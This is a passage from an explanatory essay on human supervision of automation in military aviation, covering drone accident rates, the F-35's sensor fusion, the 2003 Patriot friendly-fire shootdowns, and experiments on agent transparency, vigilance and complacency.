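Poor training is another possible explanation. Robert Herz, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had studied the accidents for a doctorate, found human error in 71 per cent of those between 2003 and 2006. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the service was sending pilots to war with the bare minimum of training. Herz and Young could both be right, since a difficult control station would be even harder to use after a short course.

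The Army's Hunter and Shadow drones allow a fairer comparison. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter by hand, using a control box like a hobbyist's. Left and right were reversed whenever the aircraft flew towards the pilot. Williams, who reviewed military drone accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that pilots' landing errors played a part in 7 of the Hunter's 32 accidents, or 22 per cent. The Shadow landed automatically, which removed these errors, but failures of its landing system played a part in 6 of its 24 accidents, or 25 per cent. Landing problems therefore contributed to a similar share of accidents whether a pilot or a computer landed the aircraft. Williams gives no flying hours for either drone, so the Shadow may still have crashed less often.

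### Accidents per flying hour

Drone accident rates depend heavily on when they are measured. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, several times the rate for two of its crewed aircraft, the U-2 spy plane and the A-10 attack jet. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) objects that this compares a new aircraft with old ones. By the end of that period, the Predator fleet had flown about 140,000 hours and the A-10 fleet more than 4 million, and accident rates usually fall as a fleet flies more hours.

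Drones compare better with crewed aircraft when both are at a similar age. *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, a 2014 Air Force article by Stanley, gives a rate of 1.93 per 100,000 hours for the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. In their early years, the F-16 fighter had a rate of 3.68 and the F-15 had 1.26. Stanley also claims that drones are much safer than private and other non-commercial flying, which has more than 12 accidents per 100,000 hours. That comparison is unfair because civilian statistics count any accident with a serious injury or substantial damage, while Stanley's figure for drones counts losses.

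The last three rows show more recent rates, calculated from accident counts and flying hours reported in Air Force Times (2024) and, for the Army's Gray Eagle, in Army Times.

| Aircraft | Period | What the rate counts | Per 100,000 flight hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Five years to 2005 | Aircraft lost | 14.2 | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
| U-2 (crewed) | Five years to 2005 | Aircraft lost | 3.0 | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
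| A-10 (crewed) | Five years to 2005 | Aircraft lost | 1.6 | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
| Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together | Published 2014 | Aircraft lost | 3.23 | Stanley |
| Reaper | Published 2014 | Mishaps, class not given | 1.93 | Stanley |
| Global Hawk | Five years, published 2014 | Mishaps, class not given | 0 | Stanley |
| All Air Force drones | 2016 | Class A | 3.58 | Air Force Times |
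| All Air Force drones | 2023 | Class A | 2.91 | Air Force Times |
| All crewed Air Force aircraft | 2023 | Class A | 1.18 | Air Force Times |
| Gray Eagle | 2011 | All classes | 3.7 | Army Times |
| Gray Eagle | 2016 | All classes | 19.6 | Army Times |
| Gray Eagle | 2017 | All classes | 15.5 | Army Times |

The Global Hawk, the most automated of these aircraft, had a five-year accident rate of zero. But the whole fleet had flown only about 207,000 hours by 2017, too few to show that its underlying rate is lower than the crewed fleet's 1.18. The U-2, which has a pilot aboard, also had a five-year rate of zero.

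The Gray Eagle is the most relevant aircraft here because it is closely related to the Predator and has the feature that Young wanted. The U.S. Department of Defense reported that by December 2010, the first two sets sent to war had flown more than 10,000 hours without an accident. This is limited evidence of an improvement, because even at the Predator's old rate, the Army would have expected to lose only one or two aircraft in that time and would have had about a one in four chance of losing none.

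Then the rate rose fivefold in five years, although a maturing fleet should have become safer. Between 2011 and 2017, the Gray Eagle had 54 mishaps, 35 of them Class A. If the same share of its mishaps were Class A in 2016, its Class A rate that year was about 13 per 100,000 hours. That was more than three times the rate for the Air Force's drones, even though the Army was the service with automatic landing. Part of the gap may exist because the Army counted an accident as Class A at a million dollars of damage, while the Air Force's threshold was higher.

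Landing had little to do with the 35 Class A mishaps. At least eleven seem to have come from engine trouble and seven from lost radio links. In four, the aircraft did something nobody had commanded. Three aircraft crashed on mountainsides, and two ran out of fuel while circling. Major General Frank Tate, a director of Army aviation, told the paper that breakdowns are especially serious in drones because nobody is aboard to take the controls and land the aircraft gently.

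The crews still made mistakes, but increasingly before the flight or at the keyboard. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) attributes 41 per cent of Gray Eagle mishaps over five years to human error. In one of its examples from Army drones, the crew didn't load the terrain data, and the aircraft flew into the ground. In another, the crew entered the wrong instructions for a lost link, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched. Both were failures of programming, one of the functions Sheridan lists for a supervisor.

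The Shadow's record may explain why Young thought so well of the Army's drones. Shadows had 69 mishaps in 2011, or 54 per 100,000 hours. Of the 271 Shadow mismishaps that Army Times counted, only one was Class A, a mid-air collision with a transport plane. A Shadow costs so little that the Army can destroy one without reaching the million-dollar limit for Class A. The Shadow also makes shorter flights than the Predator, so it lands more often per hour in the air. A rate per hour therefore makes it look worse than a rate per landing would.

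The Air Force eventually adopted automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper. Defense Daily's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reports that an officer promised automatic landing for the large drones soon after Young's criticism. The service's overall drone figures don't isolate the effect of this change, because they mix aircraft types and causes. Reapers have continued to crash for other reasons. Task & Purpose counts twelve lost outside combat since 2021 through pilots' mistakes and mechanical failures, including one whose propeller came off over the Mediterranean.

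### The taxi speed nobody saw

Planners program the Global Hawk's entire flight beforehand, from take-off to landing, and the crew monitors the aircraft and works its sensors. In the planning process behind the accident Williams describes, negotiations over targets and routes could begin 270 days before a flight, and writing and validating the plan took another three to five weeks.

During the flight, the electronics compartment had trouble regulating its temperature. The aircraft diverted to an alternate airport already in its plan and landed safely. The crew then commanded it to taxi, unaware that a bug in the planning software had entered a taxi speed of 155 knots (about 290 kilometres per hour) for that point on the route. The aircraft accelerated as instructed until it was going too fast for a turn. It ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

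The sideways force needed to round a corner grows with the square of the speed, so it would be more than a hundred times as large at 155 knots as at 15. Anyone taxiing by hand would have slowed down long before the force became a problem. The Global Hawk's speed control was designed only to match the target speed, so it did not slow down, even though the target was absurdly high for taxiing.

The mistake was in the plan before take-off, but the crew had little chance of finding it. Williams cites an analysis by Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force major, which suggested that operators did not closely monitor the planning software. The aircraft's status reports arrived in hexadecimal, a base-16 code for computers, and showed no trends. Williams proposes that crews be able to see the aircraft's planned speed before they order it to taxi.

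A Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, crashed in November 2000 through a similar chain of events. Ground handlers had damaged its antennas, so its radar altimeter read 2 feet while it hovered at 500 feet. The crew ordered it to land. It descended 2 feet, calculated that it had reached the ground and shut down its engine.

A Shadow aircraft was damaged when its automatic landing system failed, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken and never received the command, so the ground station's software kept it pending until it was acknowledged. The same station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The second aircraft received the old command, stopped its engine and crashed too.

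Handovers of this kind rarely occur in an aircraft with a pilot aboard. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) lists them as one of three flight-control problems in drones, along with reversed controls and automation itself. Automatic landing solves the problem of reversed controls but not that of handovers.

Better-developed drones have had the same problem. In June 2016, a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper at 8,500 feet without noticing that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When they engaged the setting, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and used a command that gave manual control quickly but also switched off the automatic stall protection. The pilot then went back to the handover checklist while the aircraft slowed, stalled and spiralled into the ground. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that a pilot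 on board might have felt and heard the stall coming.

None of these cases gives an accident rate. Williams had only three accident reports for the Global Hawk, and many of the military records he used were only one sentence long. The cases do show that the automation often followed its instructions and sensor readings exactly. More reliable computers would not have prevented the taxi accident unless someone had also corrected the plan.

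### What airliners can and can't prove

Airliners make far more flights, and their accidents are better recorded. In its yearly accident statistics, Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpits, and each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. The first, from the 1950s, had dials and simple autopilots. The second had more capable autopilots and automatic throttles. The third, from the early 1980s, brought screens and computers that follow a flight plan. The fourth began with the Airbus A320 in 1988 and has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

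Airbus has an obvious interest in this way of counting, because it pioneered the technology that defines the fourth generation. Its scheme puts Boeing's best-selling 737 in the third, including the newest version, the 737 MAX. Boeing's own yearly statistics list accident rates by aircraft type. Boeing also sells aircraft partly on their safety, but its figures are a useful check on Airbus's.

The version of the 737 that entered service in the late 1990s is the natural comparison for the A320. They are about the same size, fly similar routes and have engines of similar age, but the 737 has conventional controls and no Airbus-style envelope protection. In Boeing's figures, both have had roughly one fatal accident in every ten million flights, and the 737's rate is far lower than that of its 1960s predecessors. Much of the improvement between generations must therefore come from something other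 than fly-by-wire.

Factors other than automation could also explain why newer aircraft have fewer accidents. Newer jets have more reliable engines, and their pilots train in better simulators. Airlines have learned from decades of accident investigations and now routinely check recorded flight data for near misses. Old aircraft also tend to end up with poorer airlines and cargo operators, often at airports with less equipment, so a 1960s design flying today faces greater risks than a new one for reasons unrelated to its cockpit.

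Automation's contribution is clearer when accidents are separated by kind. Loss of control, in which an aircraft stalls or rolls beyond its pilots' control, became much rarer in the fourth generation. Airbus puts the drop from the third generation at three quarters or more. Envelope protection is designed to prevent these accidents, so it is a plausible cause, although the 737's good record suggests that the benefit to overall safety is smaller than that figure implies.

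Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, have fallen much less than some other types of accident and are now among the most common serious accidents. They often begin with an approach that is too fast or too high, which the pilots should have abandoned. An autopilot can fly an accurate approach, but in most airliners the crew still has to decide whether to continue it, and the runway may be wetter or shorter than they think.

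The other large fall was in crashes where pilots flew a working aircraft into a hillside or the sea without realising where they were. It came from the third generation onwards, when cockpits gained moving maps and, from the 1990s, warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Airlines also fitted these warning systems to many older jets. In most airliners the system only warns the pilots of high ground ahead, and they pull up by hand.

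## What information should reach the person in command?

A terrain warning sums up the situation in two words, "pull up". Pilots rarely need more, because the right response is nearly always the same. A fighter pilot deciding whether to shoot needs a fuller summary of which aircraft are nearby, where they are going and whose side they are on. Animats's argument that the pilot should be a tactician depends on computers producing that summary well.

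In older fighters, crews combined the information from different sensors in their heads. Skaff (2013), a Lockheed Martin engineer who worked on the F-35's cockpit, writes that experienced weapon systems officers, the second crew members who ran the sensors, did this extremely well but needed hundreds of hours to learn it. Many later fighters show the contacts from every sensor on one screen. The crew no longer has to compare several displays, but each sensor's contacts have their own marks, so a single aircraft may appear three times. The F-35 has only one seat and relies on sensor fusion, in which software combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate of each object.

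### From several detections to one symbol

In *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification*, Lockheed Martin engineers Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018) describe how the company designed the aircraft's mission systems to return the pilot to "the role of tactician". Pilots of earlier fighters spent minutes setting up radar scans and adjusting their angle and sensitivity, whereas in the F-35, software points the sensors.

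For example, an F-35 might encounter an unknown aircraft 40 kilometres ahead. The F-35's radar times the echo from the aircraft, which gives an accurate distance but only a rough direction. An infrared camera detects the heat of the aircraft's engine and gives an accurate direction but no distance. A radio receiver picks up signals from the aircraft's own radar and compares them with a stored library of known transmitters. The F-35's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system also sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

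Each sensor discards signals below a set threshold to filter out background noise. If the threshold is too high, the display omits real aircraft, and if it is too low, the display shows objects that aren't there. A sensor may also miss an aircraft because it is pointed elsewhere. According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*, the F-35's infrared cameras cover the whole sphere around it, about four times the area the radar covers. When one sensor detects something, the fusion software points the others in the same direction.

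Next, the software has to work out which detections come from the same aircraft. Suppose the radar puts an aircraft 500 metres to the right of the F-35's path, with a typical error of 700 metres. The infrared sensor's direction, combined with the radar's distance, puts it 100 metres to the right, with a typical error of 70. Two such readings of the same aircraft would typically differ by about 700 metres, and these differ by only 400, so the software matches them and discards the possibility that two aircraft are flying close together. If the match is wrong, two aircraft appear as one symbol. One aircraft can also appear as two if the software misses a match. Lemons and colleagues write that duplicates were a serious problem, partly because F-35s share their tracks by radio and the same aircraft can arrive in several reports. The last few software versions of the development programme concentrated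 on clearing up the clutter.

The software then estimates the position. A standard method weights each reading by the inverse square of its typical error:

position = (500/700² + 100/70²) / (1/700² + 1/70²) ≈ 104 metres

typical error = 1 / √(1/700² + 1/70²) ≈ 70 metres

The infrared reading counts a hundred times as much as the radar reading, so the estimate is close to the infrared one. The computer calculates the error from the accuracy of the sensors and ignores the gap between their readings, so it still reports an error of 70 metres if it has wrongly matched readings from two different aircraft. The pilot then sees a steady symbol in the direction of one aircraft and at the distance of the other, where there may be no aircraft.

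The software identifies an aircraft by estimating its allegiance, class and type, and gives a confidence for each estimate. The pilot can program a rule for how much evidence is enough to declare an aircraft hostile. If the rule requires 95 per cent confidence, an aircraft at 96 per cent and another at 99.9 per cent both qualify, although the first identification would be wrong one time in 25 and the second one time in a thousand. If the display shows only the category, the pilot can't see that one identification is less certain than the other. A wrong identification also looks normal, because the symbol is in the right place and moves as an aircraft should.

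About once a second, the software checks whether each track is accurate and complete enough, and assigns sensors to fill any gaps. It sends the same tracks to the display and to the system that aims the weapons, so a match between the pilot's screen and the missile's target is not evidence that either is correct.

Aviation Today (2018) called the early development of the F-35's sensor fusion rocky but reported that Lockheed Martin and the military were happy with it by then. Lemons and colleagues mention a kill ratio of 20 to 1 in a large 2017 US exercise. The F-35 is also hard to detect on radar, so the ratio can't show how much of the advantage came from fusion.

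Identification is still under development. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that an AI model had, for the first time, put an independent identification on the pilot's display during a flight. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* reports that the demonstration presented the fusion system with a confusing situation. A second identification shows the pilot disagreement that a single fused answer would hide. But if both identifications rely on the same receiver, they can share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

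### Who chooses what the pilot sees?

Fusion produces a summary, but designers must still decide how much of the underlying detail a person should be able to see. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how technicians and plant operators find faults, noticed that they kept switching between thinking about what a system was for and what its parts were doing. He arranged these ways of describing a system in five levels, which he called an abstraction hierarchy. The right-hand column applies the levels to a patrol aircraft that may be short of fuel.

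| Level | What it describes | On the patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Patrol until noon and return with fuel in reserve |
| Abstract function | Balances that must hold | Fuel loaded equals fuel burned plus fuel left |
| Generalised function | Processes | The tanks feed the engine |
| Physical function | Parts and their condition | The left fuel pump is running |
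| Physical form | Location and appearance | The pump is at the root of the left wing |

The crew can move up the hierarchy to see why something matters and down to see how it works. Suppose they loaded 8,000 kilograms of fuel, the engine has burned 3,000 and the gauges show 4,400. Each number looks normal on its own, but 600 kilograms are missing. A display that compared the fuel loaded with the fuel burned and remaining would reveal the leak, and the crew could then move down to the tanks and pipes to find it. A display that showed only "patrol can continue" would hide the leak until the aircraft had lost its reserve.

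Around 1990, Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, a Canadian engineer, turned this into a method called ecological interface design. The designer works out which balances and limits govern the system and draws them so that a violation visibly changes their shape. Vicente's group tested the method on a simulated plant with two water tanks, pumps and heaters. People whose display showed the balances of water and heat as well as the components were generally better at diagnosing faults than people who saw the components alone. The groups were small, and the designers knew the equations that governed the plant. Designers have no such equations for an enemy's behaviour in battle, so the method suits an aircraft's fuel and engines better than its tactical picture, although the ability to move between levels is useful in both.

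In the mid-1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Pilot's Associate programme. Its software was designed to infer what the pilot was doing and display the information needed for that task, rather than leave the pilot to look for it. It compared the pilot's actions with a stored network of goals and plans for achieving them. If the pilot turned towards a new contact and selected a missile, for example, the software might infer an attack and display the missile's range. Other modules assessed the situation, checked the aircraft's systems and proposed tactics.

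Such an inference can save a busy pilot several steps, but a wrong one fills the screen with information for the wrong task. If the pilot turned towards the contact only to identify it, the missile's range might replace the evidence needed for identification. The programme's designers therefore required that the associate save more effort than it took to control. In the 1990s, the US Army built a version for helicopters with a small panel that showed which task the software had inferred, so the crew could correct a wrong inference. The panel also let the crew see why the display had changed, which applied the useful part of Rasmussen's idea to the software itself.

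### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies each object that the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the operators must authorise every launch, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, the system fires unless they stop it, which is level 6. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that the Patriot's designers applied the same logic to a much more crowded and ambiguous part of the sky.

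On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

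The evidence behind the symbol was weaker than it looked. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much narrower ones. The missing IFF reply was also ambiguous. The Patriot could send an encrypted question, but the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power. All coalition aircraft could answer an unencrypted question, but nobody had loaded the codes the Patriot needed to send one. The Patriot crew couldn't easily check with anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

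The symbol also did not show how the classification was likely to change. The British inquiry concluded that if the Army crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Tornado's cockpit display was also misleading. It gave no warning of some transponder power failures, so the Tornado's crew had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

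The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but found that the rules were one of the causes. The British conclusion is more useful to a designer because it explains how a crew could follow its instructions and still shoot down an ally.

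After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Hawley, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its seeker, found one of the F/A-18s instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

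Official accounts differ on what the system had detected. US Central Command found that a battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that a headquarters then designated its path as a missile track, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's account, the track belonged to no real object. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautions that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In both accounts, the people in command had a missile track on their screens when there was no missile. In Hawley's, they also lacked a clear reminder of what the launchers would do once they were ready.

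An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

The Patriot did its intended job well in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the error rate was about one in 20,000 flights, but the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. A symbol that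 shows only "missile" omits these relative numbers, so the crew has to get them from a wider picture of the air war.

The board identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack rather than airspace full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained for twelve years mainly on ballistic missiles and were out of practice at tracking everything else.

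Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, also blamed misclassified tracks, but thought air defence was too fast and complex to do without automation. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. In the 2017 account, his main complaint is that the mode was nearly all or nothing, so operators had few chances to influence a decision. Besides better displays, the crews therefore needed time, training and a way to act on what they learned.

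### How much should the machine explain?

The shootdowns suggest that crews need to know why a computer reached its conclusion, but explanations take time to read. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested whether the benefit of explanations justifies that time. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intentions.

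Every participant used each of three displays for eight missions. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles, in text and in a diagram. The third showed all of this plus the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The two middle columns below show results from Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The last column combines them, weighted for five correct and three wrong recommendations.

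| Display | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong one | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

With the plainest display, participants were right only slightly more often than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Showing reasons helped them with both correct and wrong recommendations, while showing uncertainties helped almost entirely with the wrong ones. Neither response time nor workload increased significantly.

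These gains are large and had no apparent drawbacks, but the conditions were favourable. The agent was wrong often enough to give participants good reason to check it, whereas operators of more reliable systems tend to check less. The supporting information was always accurate, and participants had the messages they needed to spot the agent's mistakes. Even with the fullest display, they accepted nearly one in five of the wrong recommendations.

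Other experiments show that more explanation can also do harm. In one that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy through a city while an agent suggested route changes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog on the original route. When the display also gave the age of the report, the benefit disappeared. The age ought to matter, but participants may not have known how to use it, since an hour-old report of fog could still be correct or be out of date.

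*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. Seeing into an agent's workings tended to improve people's decisions and their situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. It did not add to their workload when they were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task and the design of the display. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites experiments in which explanations made no difference or made people more inclined to agree with the machine, whether it was right or wrong.

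*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* describes a newer experiment with uncrewed vehicles, which tested explanations of the automation's advice separately from statements of its confidence. A fuller explanation made participants more accurate, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their perceived workload. Labelling the advice as somewhat or highly confident didn't improve their accuracy.

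This seems to conflict with the benefit that Mercado and colleagues found from showing uncertainty. Their display probably helped because it named a specific unknown, such as the effect of fog, which participants could compare with what they knew about the mission. A label such as "somewhat confident" gives a person nothing to check. A mock cockpit that Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, exhibited in 2022 could have the same problem. According to Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*, it showed the pilot a percentage chance that the mission would succeed. If the number falls from 70 to 40, the pilot still has to find out whether the cause is a lost aircraft, a failed sensor or a new threat.

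Designers also can't rely on operators' preferences to choose a display. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better when it did.

### A symbol that the crew can question

The Patriot crew needed the missile symbol, with a few words beside it to show that the track matched a generic missile profile, that it had not answered the encrypted IFF query and that the unencrypted query was unavailable. The last item would have shown them that the lack of a reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, and given them something specific to ask the neighbouring battery. They could not have made a better decision in a minute by watching raw radar echoes.

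A summary should therefore keep its important uncertainties, stated as checkable facts. It should also keep the source of each piece of evidence, because several reports may repeat one observation. If three F-35s show the same hostile aircraft but all got it from one radar, the pilot has only one piece of evidence. Everything else can stay one step below the symbol, where the crew can reach it without having to read it every time. The convoy experiment is a reason not to put every available fact on the main display.

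Access to detailed information is useful only to people who have practised using it. Since 2003, the Army has taught Patriot trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Hawley considers this an improvement but says training is still too short and similar mistakes occur in tests when events don't follow the script.

Commanders facing a ballistic missile may have no time to query anything. Hawley notes that there is often not even time to ask the Air Force for permission to fire. In those cases, commanders have to examine the evidence before the attack, when they decide how narrow the classification criteria should be, where friendly aircraft may fly and when the launchers may fire automatically.

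## Why do people fail to notice when automation goes wrong?

A good display helps only people who look at it and understand what they see. The Patriot crew had a minute to judge one symbol, but supervisors more often sit through hours in which nothing goes wrong before a failure that may not be obvious. Some miss it because their attention has faded. Others have stopped checking a machine that has always worked, or believe the automation is doing something it isn't. These causes need different remedies. A rest break helps a tired supervisor, but it doesn't correct a pilot's mistaken belief that the automatic throttle is holding the speed.

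### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it one small step per second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in every 150 movements.

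Participants missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each of the next three. Most of the decline therefore came well before a normal working shift would end. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they kept up their initial performance. Telling them whether each response was right also helped, so tired eyes can't have been the main problem.

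Attention does fade during monitoring, but Mackworth's clock probably exaggerates the effect for most supervisors, who have other things to do. A pilot has radio calls to answer and fuel to check, and a driver can look at the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from partially automated cars. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but other studies did not find this.

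### Leaving it to the machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed the same for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

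After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its misses than those whose routine varied in reliability. In another test, participants who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The participants who had other tasks could therefore have seen the failures, but had turned their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more.

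This is complacency, which means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Predictable behaviour seems to be enough to cause it, because people in the experiment checked too little even when the routine's reliability was consistently low. This differs slightly from how complacency is often described, as too much trust in a very good machine.

It can be reasonable to check a better machine less often. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 8, so 2 get through. An improved version makes only 1 error in 1,000, but its supervisor has relaxed and catches only one error in three. On average, 0.67 errors now get through, a third as many as before, even though the supervisor has become much worse at catching them. It is dangerous, however, to assume that the supervisor still catches 80 per cent of errors, whether the machine is an autopilot or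 an AI agent that asks for approval of its actions.

Airline data give some idea of how often pilots overlook a warning in normal service. After a Boeing 737 lost speed unnoticed, British investigators looked at more than 2,300 flights. According to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013), an automatic throttle warning had stayed on for more than nine seconds in 2.5 per cent of them (nearly 60 flights), which suggests that the pilots hadn't noticed it. The FAA later ordered a better warning for the 737.

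### Does more automation make failures worse?

A person who notices that automation has failed must then do the job themselves. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants solve route-planning problems for a car with help from an expert system. For some participants the system only gave advice, and for others it made the decision alone. The system then failed, and all the participants had to decide without it.

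In a study by Endsley and Kiris, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been making the decisions themselves. The first group had taken in the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what the facts meant. Intermediate automation did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people understand a situation less deeply when they watch someone or something else decide. Researchers call the slower and poorer response the out-of-the-loop problem.

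A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more within one stage of a task or took over later stages, such as choosing the action. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
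|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

A higher degree of automation tends to improve people's performance while the automation works but worsen it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations between degree of automation and performance show how consistently performance moved in one direction, but not how far, so a designer can't use them to judge whether the loss after a failure outweighs the gain on ordinary days.

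The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments where the more automated version chose actions as well as analysing information. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This would support the fighter pilot's argument, since it suggests that computers can safely assemble the information as long as the pilot chooses the action. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for such an important rule. Most of the 18 experiments also used students as participants.

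Professionals may cope better with automation failures. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator of their control room. A computer helped the crews carry out procedures, and the degree of automation varied. With more automation, the crews were no worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness improved.

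Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer that helped the crews kept working. The study measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, which they could answer without knowing what the readings were. It had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

 

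The objections about the valve and the sample size are serious, but they weaken the nuclear result rather than reverse it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for experts in complex jobs. In another nuclear experiment, Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and lowered their workload, but also reduced their situation awareness. The lumberjack effect is well supported for students doing simple tasks, but for trained crews it is plausible but unproven.

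### The right order in the wrong mode

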